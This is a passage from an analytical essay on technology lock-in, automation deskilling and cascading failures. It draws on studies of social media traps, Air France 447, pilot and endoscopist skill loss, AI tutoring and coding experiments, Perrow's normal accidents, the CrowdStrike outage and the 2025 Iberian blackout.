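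His exact figure therefore doesn't hold for a typical American driver today, but his method still shows that a car's advantage over a bicycle is smaller than it appears. An ordinary cyclist rides at 10 or 12 miles an hour on a machine that costs very little. A car is nearly three times as fast, but perhaps only one and a half times as fast once you count the hours the driver works to pay for it.

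Even 16 miles an hour may overstate the car's benefit, because people mostly want to reach places rather than cover miles. If a supermarket five miles away replaces a shop half a mile away, the driver travels ten times as far to buy the same bread. But some of those miles take people to better jobs or to relatives they could not otherwise visit, and the calculation does not count the added value of these trips.

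Illich's threshold of 15 miles an hour is less convincing than his idea of radical monopoly. Tokyo's trains travel much faster than that, yet many people there walk to the station and to local shops. The space vehicles take up and what planners build around them probably matter more than speed.

### A trap with eleven households

Lock-in can leave people worse off by their own standards even when everyone acts sensibly. The table describes an imaginary village of eleven households with a few small shops. It gives the value, in points over a lifetime, that a household gets from living there with and without a car. Each new car takes business from the shops and makes the road less pleasant, which hurts everyone else, especially people on foot.

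| Other households with a car | Value without a car | Value with a car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 |

The first household to buy a car gains 10 points. Buying is also better than not buying in every other row, so all eleven households buy. Each ends up with 50 points, down from 100 when nobody had a car. If only one household gave up its car, it would drop from 50 points to zero.

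If a market researcher asked each of these households how much it would need to be paid to give up its car, the answer would be 50 points. That answer is correct, but it measures the value of having a car over being the only household without one. Every household is still 50 points worse off than it would be if cars had never come to the village.

An agreement to give up all the cars would restore the 100 points, but someone could then gain 10 by buying a car again, so the village would need a rule and a way to enforce it. It would not need one if the first car were worth only 90 points to its owner. Once all the households had given up their cars, nobody would want to be the first to buy one again.

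The trap becomes harder to escape over time. Suppose the shops have closed, and bringing them back would lower each household's score by 60 points. The village would then rationally keep its cars, even if everyone regretted them and trusted one another completely, because that loss would exceed the 50 points gained by going back. This is the strongest argument for Kaczynski's claim that dependence is hard to reverse.

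### Paying for everyone to quit

The village is invented, so it shows only that such traps are possible. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for a real trap among American college students. In the summer of 2023 they asked students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, along with some students who used neither or only one.

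Each user first said how much they would need to be paid to quit alone while everyone else carried on. The researchers explained that a computer would pick a random amount, and a selected student would receive it for quitting only if it was at least the price they had named. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate, since naming too high a price could make them miss an offer they would have liked. Next, they named a price for quitting if all the other participating students at their university had also been offered money to quit. Finally, they said whether they wanted all the participants, including themselves, to quit together, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for that to happen.

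| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if the others had offers too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Users thus wanted about $50 to leave on their own but would on average have paid for everyone to leave. Users differed widely, however. The median TikTok user would have paid $10 for everyone to leave, while the median Instagram user would have wanted $10 in compensation. By this measure, most Instagram users in the sample were not in a trap, and a minority who strongly disliked the app pulled the average compensation below zero.

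As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps. Users still put a large positive value on the apps when they considered everyone giving them up, so it is unlikely that the method produced the negative results or that the students just disliked phones. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason users stayed on a platform they wished did not exist. It was the main reason for 76 per cent of these users on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok. Students who did not use the platforms were willing to pay even more than users to have them switched off.

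The evidence has some weaknesses. The general exit never took place, because the plan required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up, and the researchers did not recruit that many at any university. Students in the Instagram and maps experiments had thought it about 45 per cent likely, so they were pricing something uncertain that none of them had tried. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. The answers also depend on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether they would prefer a world without TikTok, only 33 per cent of its users said yes. Some people may want a month's break with their classmates without wanting to abolish the app.

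The trap also looks like one that needs a rule to end it. Users still wanted $39 or $37 to leave when other students were also offered money to leave, which suggests that many would have happily stayed while others left. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?* (2026) reports economist Richard Holden's suggestion that influencers, or popular students on a campus, could start a collective exit. That could work where people are content to stay away once their friends have gone, but if the students' answers are a good guide, many would soon return.

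### Moen's criticism

Social media show that people can be worse off because a technology exists. Kaczynski made the much broader claim that industrial technology as a whole had been a disaster. Moen argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski reached this conclusion by counting the harms that technology causes and discounting equal harms that nature causes.

Moen finds a double standard throughout the manifesto, and the clearest evidence is a passage about disease. Kaczynski admits that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but says that he could accept the risk "stoically" because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not be stoical about their problems too. Kaczynski also treats dependence on power plants as a serious loss of control but says little about farmers who depended on rain. He complains about bureaucracies but not about tribes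 that oppressed their members. He leaves out most of the benefits of technology, and although he admits that people now live longer, he gives this little weight.

Kaczynski treats man-made harms differently from natural ones because, he says, harms imposed by other people make their victims feel humiliated and angry. Many people do resent a poisoned river more than a flood, but that resentment justifies giving man-made harms only some extra weight. A parent who loses a child to an infection suffers as badly as one who loses a child to a factory leak, even if only the second has someone to blame. Moen is right that Kaczynski's conclusion requires a much greater difference, and that Kaczynski never defends one.

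Moen is less fair when he says that Kaczynski gave industrial society no credit for letting people live in the wild because he considered any opportunity society provides worthless. The remark Moen quotes is about opportunities for the power process in general. When Kaczynski discusses leaving for the wild, he complains that hardly any wild country remains. That is a lock-in argument, and it doesn't require anyone to value nature above technology.

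### Does technology widen choice?

Technology optimists also reply that technology gives people more choices than it takes away. In an hour, a person walking at 3 miles an hour can reach any point within 3 miles, while a driver averaging 30 can reach any point within 30 miles, an area a hundred times as large. Cars matter even more to people who can hardly walk, and Kaczynski leaves them out when he describes the free man on foot.

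Kaczynski's argument also conflicts with his own definition of freedom as control over life-and-death matters. Contraception gave women a great deal of that control, because pregnancy was often dangerous and they had few reliable ways to avoid it. Before insulin became available in the 1920s, a child with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two. Kaczynski could answer that the child now depends on a drug company. That dependence is a reason to worry about the supply, but the child still has more control over life than one who is dying without insulin.

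The reply does not remove lock-in, though, because a technology can widen choice overall while taking away the option of living well without it. Those who preferred the old arrangement lose most, and other people's extra options don't compensate them. Their number varies by technology. Hardly anyone wants to go back to life before clean tap water, while many students would like a campus without TikTok.

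### What is left without Kaczynski's values

The lock-in argument still works without assuming that struggle is good for people or that natural harms matter less. The village households and the students judged their situations by their own preferences. People can freely adopt a technology, be unable to give it up alone, and all wish it had never arrived.

Some technologies trap their users, but it doesn't follow that technology as a whole does. With other numbers in the table, each additional car could make everyone in the village better off, as each new telephone made the others more useful. People would still find it hard to give up their cars, but they wouldn't want to. Showing that a technology is a trap requires finding out whether its users would prefer a world without it, and for most technologies nobody has measured this.

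Kaczynski was also wrong that people can never step back from a technology. Dutch cities were filling with cars by the early 1970s, when protests over children killed on the roads and then an oil crisis turned public opinion against cars. Governments and councils built separate cycle paths and slowed traffic, and the Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. They still own millions of cars, so they have reduced their dependence on them without ending it. On a smaller scale, Bursztyn and colleagues report that 34 American states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted phones in schools by early 2026. A pupil who gives up her phone alone misses what her friends are saying, but she misses much less if they all give up theirs too.

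People can therefore sometimes decline a technology together even when none of them could do so alone. This is harder when the old arrangements have disappeared, as with the village shops, or when the people who would have to agree live in rival countries. Lock-in can also be dangerous when nobody regrets the technology. People in a city may be delighted with their electricity supply, but they cannot give it up at short notice, and they will have to manage without it if it fails.

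## Does automation leave people unable to take over when it fails?

When a machine takes over a job, someone usually stays on in case it fails, such as the pilots of an airliner or the control-room operators of a chemical plant. Techno-skeptics argue that these people slowly lose the abilities they would need in a breakdown, until they can no longer take over. The classic account of how this happens comes from an engineering journal, and its author wanted to make automation work better.

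### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers who consider industrial plant operators slow and unreliable automate as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and also have to watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. These remaining tasks tend to be rare and hard, and the machine has taken over the easy work that kept the operators in practice.

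Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An expert who has only watched a screen for a long time may have lost this skill, and will then find it hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own corrections.

The operator also needs knowledge, which people recall easily only if they use it often, and he has to know what the plant is doing when he takes over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation.

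Watching the machine is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a human operator, the operator can hardly check those decisions as they happen.

Bainbridge concluded that the automated systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training. She also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise automated plants still had the skills they had learned from running them by hand, but their successors would lack those skills. A profession can therefore lose an ability as new members replace old ones, even if nobody forgets anything.

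She thought engineers could do a lot about this. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators, although nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. Some failures happen too fast for any person to respond, so the automatic response has to be reliable. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

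A techno-skeptic can accept all of this and still doubt that companies will do it. Training costs money every year and appears to achieve nothing while the machine works.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's civil aviation investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from the plane's recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

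The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer matched, the autopilot disconnected, and the less experienced of the two copilots took the controls.

Very little was wrong with the aircraft. The speed display on the left side of the cockpit was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the BEA's simulation showed that if he had left his control stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but hardly changed its pitch or height. Instead he pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but he mostly kept pulling. The stall warning sounded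 continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

Bainbridge had described most of this in general terms. Long-haul pilots do most of their manual flying near the ground, and the copilot at the controls had made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings in the previous six months, during 368 hours of flying. Neither copilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings at that height. The captain entered the cockpit during the emergency and had not seen how it began.

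The automation also made the problem harder to understand. In normal flight the A330's computers prevent a stall, but they drop this protection when they lose reliable speed readings. The BEA thought the copilot might have gone on believing the aircraft could not stall. The stall warning stopped working at very low measured speeds. When the copilot did lower the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

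The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of the same fault, in which A330s and similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. All of them stayed within safe flying limits. But it found no sign that any of the crews had followed the official procedure, and four crews had not recognised the problem. The episodes were short, and the crews came through them on basic flying ability, without properly diagnosing the fault.

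The copilots of flight 447 had never been trained to handle an airliner by hand at high altitude, so, like Bainbridge's later generation of operators, they lacked the skill rather than having forgotten it. The BEA blamed a long chain of causes, including surprise and confusing displays, but it also concluded that airline training in general did not convincingly build or maintain the skills pilots need to recognise a stall.

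In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, but on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Prosecutors had argued that Airbus underestimated the danger of the equipment faults and that Air France failed to train its crews adequately. dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports that both companies plan to appeal.

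### What pilots forget

One crash is weak evidence about pilots in general. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues used a simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches with different amounts of automation, while the researchers graded how well they kept to their assigned course, speed and height. The pilots also had to navigate without the flight computer and recognise instrument failures after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. In one failure, a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

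The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, although only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with all the aids switched off. During arrivals, they missed 15 per cent of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots when flying fully by hand, compared with 8 per cent on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pilots did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position, remembering what to do next and noticing failed instruments. None of them had been practising navigation by radio beacons. When they had to navigate this way, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Their misses had averaged 700 to 1,000 feet when they followed a route programmed into the computer, even if they steered by hand.

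The researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about every two minutes or so. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, but only 7 per cent of the time when they flew fully by hand. How often a pilot's mind wandered while using automation was related to the pilot's performance on the mental tasks, so staying engaged may help preserve these skills.

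Casner and colleagues point out that a 1971 experiment found the same pattern. Pilots who trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months retained their aircraft control skills well but forgot procedures.

The simulator study tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show that their skills had ever been better. Sixteen pilots are also too few to rule out a moderate decline in handling. All of them had learned to fly on basic instruments early in training, so the encouraging result on handling may not apply to pilots who never learned this thoroughly. Airline pilots need to navigate by radio beacons only if better equipment fails, so some of the skill they had lost may not matter much.

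### Endoscopists before and after AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In a large American study in 2014, Douglas Corley and colleagues found that each additional percentage point in this share was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer after the examination.

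In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors there performed with the AI off. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

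The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But it may have had other causes. Once the AI arrived, the centres chose at random which examinations would use it, but the study compared an earlier period with a later one and had no control group of centres that carried on without AI. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, noticed that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors who do many more examinations may get tired or rush them.

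Another figure makes deskilling a less convincing explanation for the whole drop. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If they had only become dependent on the AI, their rate with it on should have been at least as high as before. Something else probably changed too, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients.

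Any remaining effect might be a lapse of attention more than a lost skill. A doctor used to having growths pointed out may search less carefully without that help, and might recover within a week of working unaided. Three months of data cannot settle which it is. There is also evidence against deskilling from another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called its results "a reassuring signal".

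### Pupils and programmers

Automation may also keep beginners from acquiring skills. This is easier to test than skill loss, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help from AI.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four mathematics sessions, some classes practised with their notes and textbooks, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher. When all the pupils then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the book group, while those who had used the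 hint-giving version did about as well as the book group.

The harm therefore came from a particular way of using AI, and fairly simple changes removed most of it. But the tutor's large advantage in practice also disappeared in the exam. The study covered only one school. Pupils sat each exam right after practising, so the results don't show what they would have known a year later. The chatbot also got about half the problems wrong. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which could help pupils learn or just make copying more rewarding.

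Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious interest in an unflattering result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

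The largest gap was in questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work, a skill people need to check code an AI has written. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well, while those who had it write everything did badly. The researchers did not assign these habits at random, though, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway. The experiment lasted little more than an hour and involved a single library. It did not test the effects of using an assistant for years, or whether programmers will still need to know such libraries well.

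### Plato and the airlines

This worry dates back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who rejects writing because people will trust marks on a page and stop exercising their memories. The king was probably right about memory, since few people can now recite an epic poem. But a literate society knows far more than anyone could memorise, so hardly anybody regrets the exchange.

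Most people can't make a fire without matches or find a square root by hand, and they are no worse off for it. Matches and calculators are cheap and easy to replace when they fail. A reader never has to take over from a book within seconds, as a pilot may from an autopilot.

Aviation is a better test, and its record favours the optimists. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers' risk of dying in an accident or attack fell about 39-fold, from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Over those decades airlines automated navigation and much of the flying.

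Automation accounts for only part of the improvement, because engines, weather forecasts and crew training improved too. But if pilots lost skills in that period, the loss was clearly smaller than the gains. Airbus's accident statistics also show that airliners with computers that prevent stalls, including the A330, have far fewer fatal losses of control per flight than the generation before them. Airbus has an interest in reporting this, and newer aircraft are better in other ways. Even so, a modern airliner with slightly rusty pilots is a more sensible choice than a 1960s one with excellent pilots.

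### Rarer failures and worse ones

Accident rates do not show whether pilots have become worse at handling emergencies, because automation can prevent enough emergencies to lower the rate even if they have. The table gives invented figures for three fleets.

| Fleet | Emergencies the crew must handle, per million flights | Share that end in a crash | Crashes per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
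| Little automation, practised crews | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Automation, unpractised crews | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Automation, practised crews | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |

From the first row to the second, flying becomes four times safer even though crews become five times worse at handling emergencies. The last column alone doesn't show the crews' decline.

If a software fault disabled the automation on 1,000 aircraft in flight at once, unpractised crews would lose 100 of them and practised crews would lose 20. The fleet with little automation would have no such fault.

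Automation may still be worth having. With unpractised crews it prevents three crashes per million flights, so it saves more aircraft than it loses as long as such a fault happens less often than once in about 33 million flights, which is somewhat less than a year of the world's airline traffic. It would be very surprising if the fault were that common. But a hundred crashes in one day could do more damage than a hundred spread over decades, because rescuers, hospitals and investigators could not cope. And if the fault has never happened, the safety record contains almost no information about how bad it would be. The likelihood of such simultaneous failures depends on how systems are connected.

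The techno-skeptic is therefore right that a good safety record can hide a decline in people's ability to take over. But the table's third row counts against the wider argument, because the automated fleet with practised crews is safer than the one with unpractised crews, whether or not the fault occurs. Automation often erodes people's skills, but practice can prevent much of that loss if somebody pays for it.

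Airlines now pay for pilots to practise some of the skills they need when automation fails. After the crash of Air France flight 447, the BEA, France's accident investigator, called for regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. Since March 2019 the American regulator has required airline pilots to use simulators to practise recovering from full stalls and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Independent investigators and regulators who can order training helped bring this about, and most workplaces that adopt AI have neither.

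### When losing a skill is dangerous

Losing a skill matters most when somebody has to take over quickly. A driver whose satellite navigation fails can pull over and ask the way, and a lift can stop safely between floors without anyone on board knowing how it works, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Designers can sometimes remove the danger by making a machine fail safely, so that it doesn't matter whether its users have lost the skill.

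Where people do need a fallback, a small group of experts can preserve the skill for everyone else. The United States Naval Academy stopped requiring midshipmen to learn to navigate by the stars in 1998, when satellite positioning seemed to have made it pointless. It brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or attack the satellites. This was fairly easy because merchant navy officers had kept learning celestial navigation, so there were still people to teach it. A small group of experts is much less useful when machines fail everywhere at once, because there are too few of them to take over at every site.

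How quickly training can restore the skill also matters. The studies of pilots suggest that people who once learned to control an aircraft well need only occasional practice at it, but must rehearse procedures and diagnosis much more often. If the Polish doctors had mainly stopped concentrating, they may need little more than regular sessions without AI. Restoring a skill takes far longer if the people who could teach it have retired, and there is no time to retrain during a power cut or after an aircraft stalls.

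By these standards, forgetting how to find square roots is harmless, and the weakness that flight 447 exposed was dangerous but correctable. Programming is harder to judge. Many people who now check AI-written code learned to program before AI could do it, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's automated plants. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that their successors could still learn to debug if they use AI to explain code as well as to write it, but employers who mainly reward speed give them little reason to use it that way.

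## Do complex, connected systems make large breakdowns unavoidable?

Bainbridge thought training and good design could keep operators able to cope with a breakdown. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that in some systems nobody, however well trained, can understand what is going wrong in time. He blamed the structure of the system more than its operators, and he thought the usual remedy of adding alarms and safety devices could make things worse.

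### Complexity and coupling

A system has what Perrow called interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. When a machine on an assembly line breaks, the next one stops, and everyone can see why. But in a chemical plant, a single pipe may heat two tanks, so a fault in one tank can produce a puzzling reading in the other.

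Tight coupling leaves no slack between the steps of a process. *Normal Accidents* gives the example of a university, which is complex but loosely coupled because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can delay a bad decision. A dam is fairly simple but tightly coupled, and when part of it fails, nobody can isolate the damage. Perrow combined complexity and coupling in a table.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
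|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly lines, post offices | Dams, railways |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |

He expected "normal accidents" in the bottom right corner, where several small faults can combine in a way nobody has imagined and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that "normal" here means inevitable given how the system works, not frequent.

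Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also need two incompatible kinds of management. Operators need the freedom to improvise when they face a fault nobody has seen before. But tight coupling means that one operator's improvisation immediately affects everyone else's work, so somebody at the centre has to control what they all do. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well.

Perrow objected to safety devices because each one adds parts that can fail or interact with the old ones. At Chernobyl in 1986, a test of a new safety system helped cause the explosion. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, Perrow held that such devices add as much risk as they remove. That is hard to believe as a general rule. The computers that keep airliners from stalling confused the crew of Air France 447, but airliners with these computers lose control far less often than older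 ones.

Perrow objected to particular technologies rather than to technology as such. He wanted societies to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and to restrict genetic engineering and some shipping. He thought chemical plants, aviation and mining were worth keeping and improving.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but maintenance workers had left the valves in the pumps' pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed again within seconds but stuck open.

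A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed. The light showed only that the signal holding the valve open had stopped. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps began to replace it, but the operators cut the flow because one gauge suggested that the reactor system had too much water, and they had learned in training to fear overfilling it. About half the reactor core melted.

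Very little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on public health. The clean-up took 14 years and cost about a billion dollars.

None of these faults was remarkable. The operators' actions made sense given what the light and the gauge seemed to indicate, so Perrow thought it unfair to blame the accident on operator error.

But the accident was more foreseeable than he suggested, even if the combination of faults may have baffled the operators at the time. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors understood what had happened and warned in writing that it could happen again elsewhere, but the company did not pass the warning on to the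 operators at Three Mile Island.

### How a cascade grows

A simple model shows how much the connections matter. Suppose each failure causes on average $R$ further failures. One failure then leads to $R$ more, those lead to $R^2$ more, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

The table also shows the share of cascades that stop at the first failure, assuming that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events.

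| $R$ | Expected total failures | Share that stop at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 | No finite limit | 37% |

When $R$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade becomes ten times larger, but the share of cascades that stop immediately hardly changes. An engineer who watched only everyday faults might not notice that the system had become much more dangerous. Even at 0.9, nearly three-quarters of cascades end within five failures, but a few very large ones raise the average to ten.

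If each failure causes more than one further failure on average, a cascade may never die out by itself. In a real system, it stops when it runs out of parts to damage or when somebody cuts the connections.

The size of the system doesn't appear in the formula. A system with twice as many parts will have about twice as many initial faults, but if $R$ stays the same and well below 1, the average cascade will be no larger. Kaczynski's claim that a larger system breaks down more painfully therefore requires either that growth raises $R$ or that $R$ is already close to or above 1. Growth may well raise $R$ if firms cut spare capacity to save money. But engineers can also lower $R$, and lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 would prevent nine-tenths of the expected failures.

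### Networks that need each other

The model treats every failure alike, but modern networks also depend on other networks. Power stations need communications to coordinate their output, and the communications equipment needs electricity. The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010).

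One model has two networks in which every point depends on a partner in the other network. When some points in the first network fail at random, others lose their connection to its main body and stop working too. The partners of all these points in the second network then fail, which cuts off more points there. The damage passes back and forth until it stops or destroys both networks.

A pair of dependent networks collapses much more abruptly than a single network. In a large, random single network where each point has four links on average, about 55 per cent of the original points remain connected after 38 per cent have failed, and about 54 per cent after 39 per cent have failed. The network declines gradually and falls apart completely only when three-quarters of its points have failed. In a pair of dependent networks of the same kind, about 37 per cent of the points still work after 38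 per cent of the first network has failed, but none work after 39 per cent has failed.

A single network with a few very well-connected hubs withstands random failures better than one whose points all have similar numbers of links. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that when two networks depend on each other, such hubs make them more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected point in the other.

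The abrupt collapse depends on assuming that every point needs a partner in the other network. Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin found that if few enough points depend on the other network, for example because the rest have backup batteries, the decline becomes gradual again.

A more serious objection is that electricity doesn't spread through a real grid as it does in the model. Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) compared the model with others that include the physics of power flow and the use of communications to control the grid during a crisis. In all but the most extreme of these, connecting the two networks more closely made the grid less vulnerable. Buldyrev and colleagues proved that dependence between networks can cause sudden collapse, but whether it does in a particular country depends on details their model leaves out.

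### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file telling their computers what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file used a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program reading it supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never needed the missing value, but one of the new rules required it. The program tried to read a value that wasn't there, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

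CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The company did not release such files to a small group of customers first, a precaution it introduced afterwards.

According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the file disabled more than 8 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that more than 97 per cent of the affected software was running again by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

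The computers failed together because they ran the same program, and engineers call this a common-mode failure. It was not mainly a cascade, since one crashed computer did not crash the next. The model with $R$ does not cover common-mode failures, and their size depends mostly on how many people use the same product.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity within about half a minute of the first major disconnection. Excessive voltage caused the blackout. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy in alternating current. That morning the grid operators had calmed oscillations in the European grid partly by connecting more lines, which also raised the voltage.

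ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence:

- At 12:32:57, plants near Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, plants in five provinces disconnected, removing 928 megawatts.
- At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

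Protective relays switch off a plant when the voltage is high enough to damage it. But the Granada plants had been absorbing reactive power, so switching them off raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then switched those plants off too. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) describes this as a positive feedback, in which $R$ is in effect above 1. Automatic systems then cut off customers, which is the right response to a power shortage but does not lower the voltage and can raise it.

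The grid was vulnerable for many reasons. Renewable plants ran on a fixed setting that did not respond to voltage. Some conventional generators did not provide the voltage support that the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty for failing to do so. Many relays had unsuitable settings, and the trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules. Operators had to switch on the shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. Albustami and Taha note that manual control was too slow to respond in the last 38 seconds.

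*Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* (Pastucha, 2025) reports that the Iberian blackout affected sixty million people. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (Bayern Innovativ, 2026) reports that power was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. in Portugal and 4 a.m. in Spain, about 12 and 16 hours after the failure.

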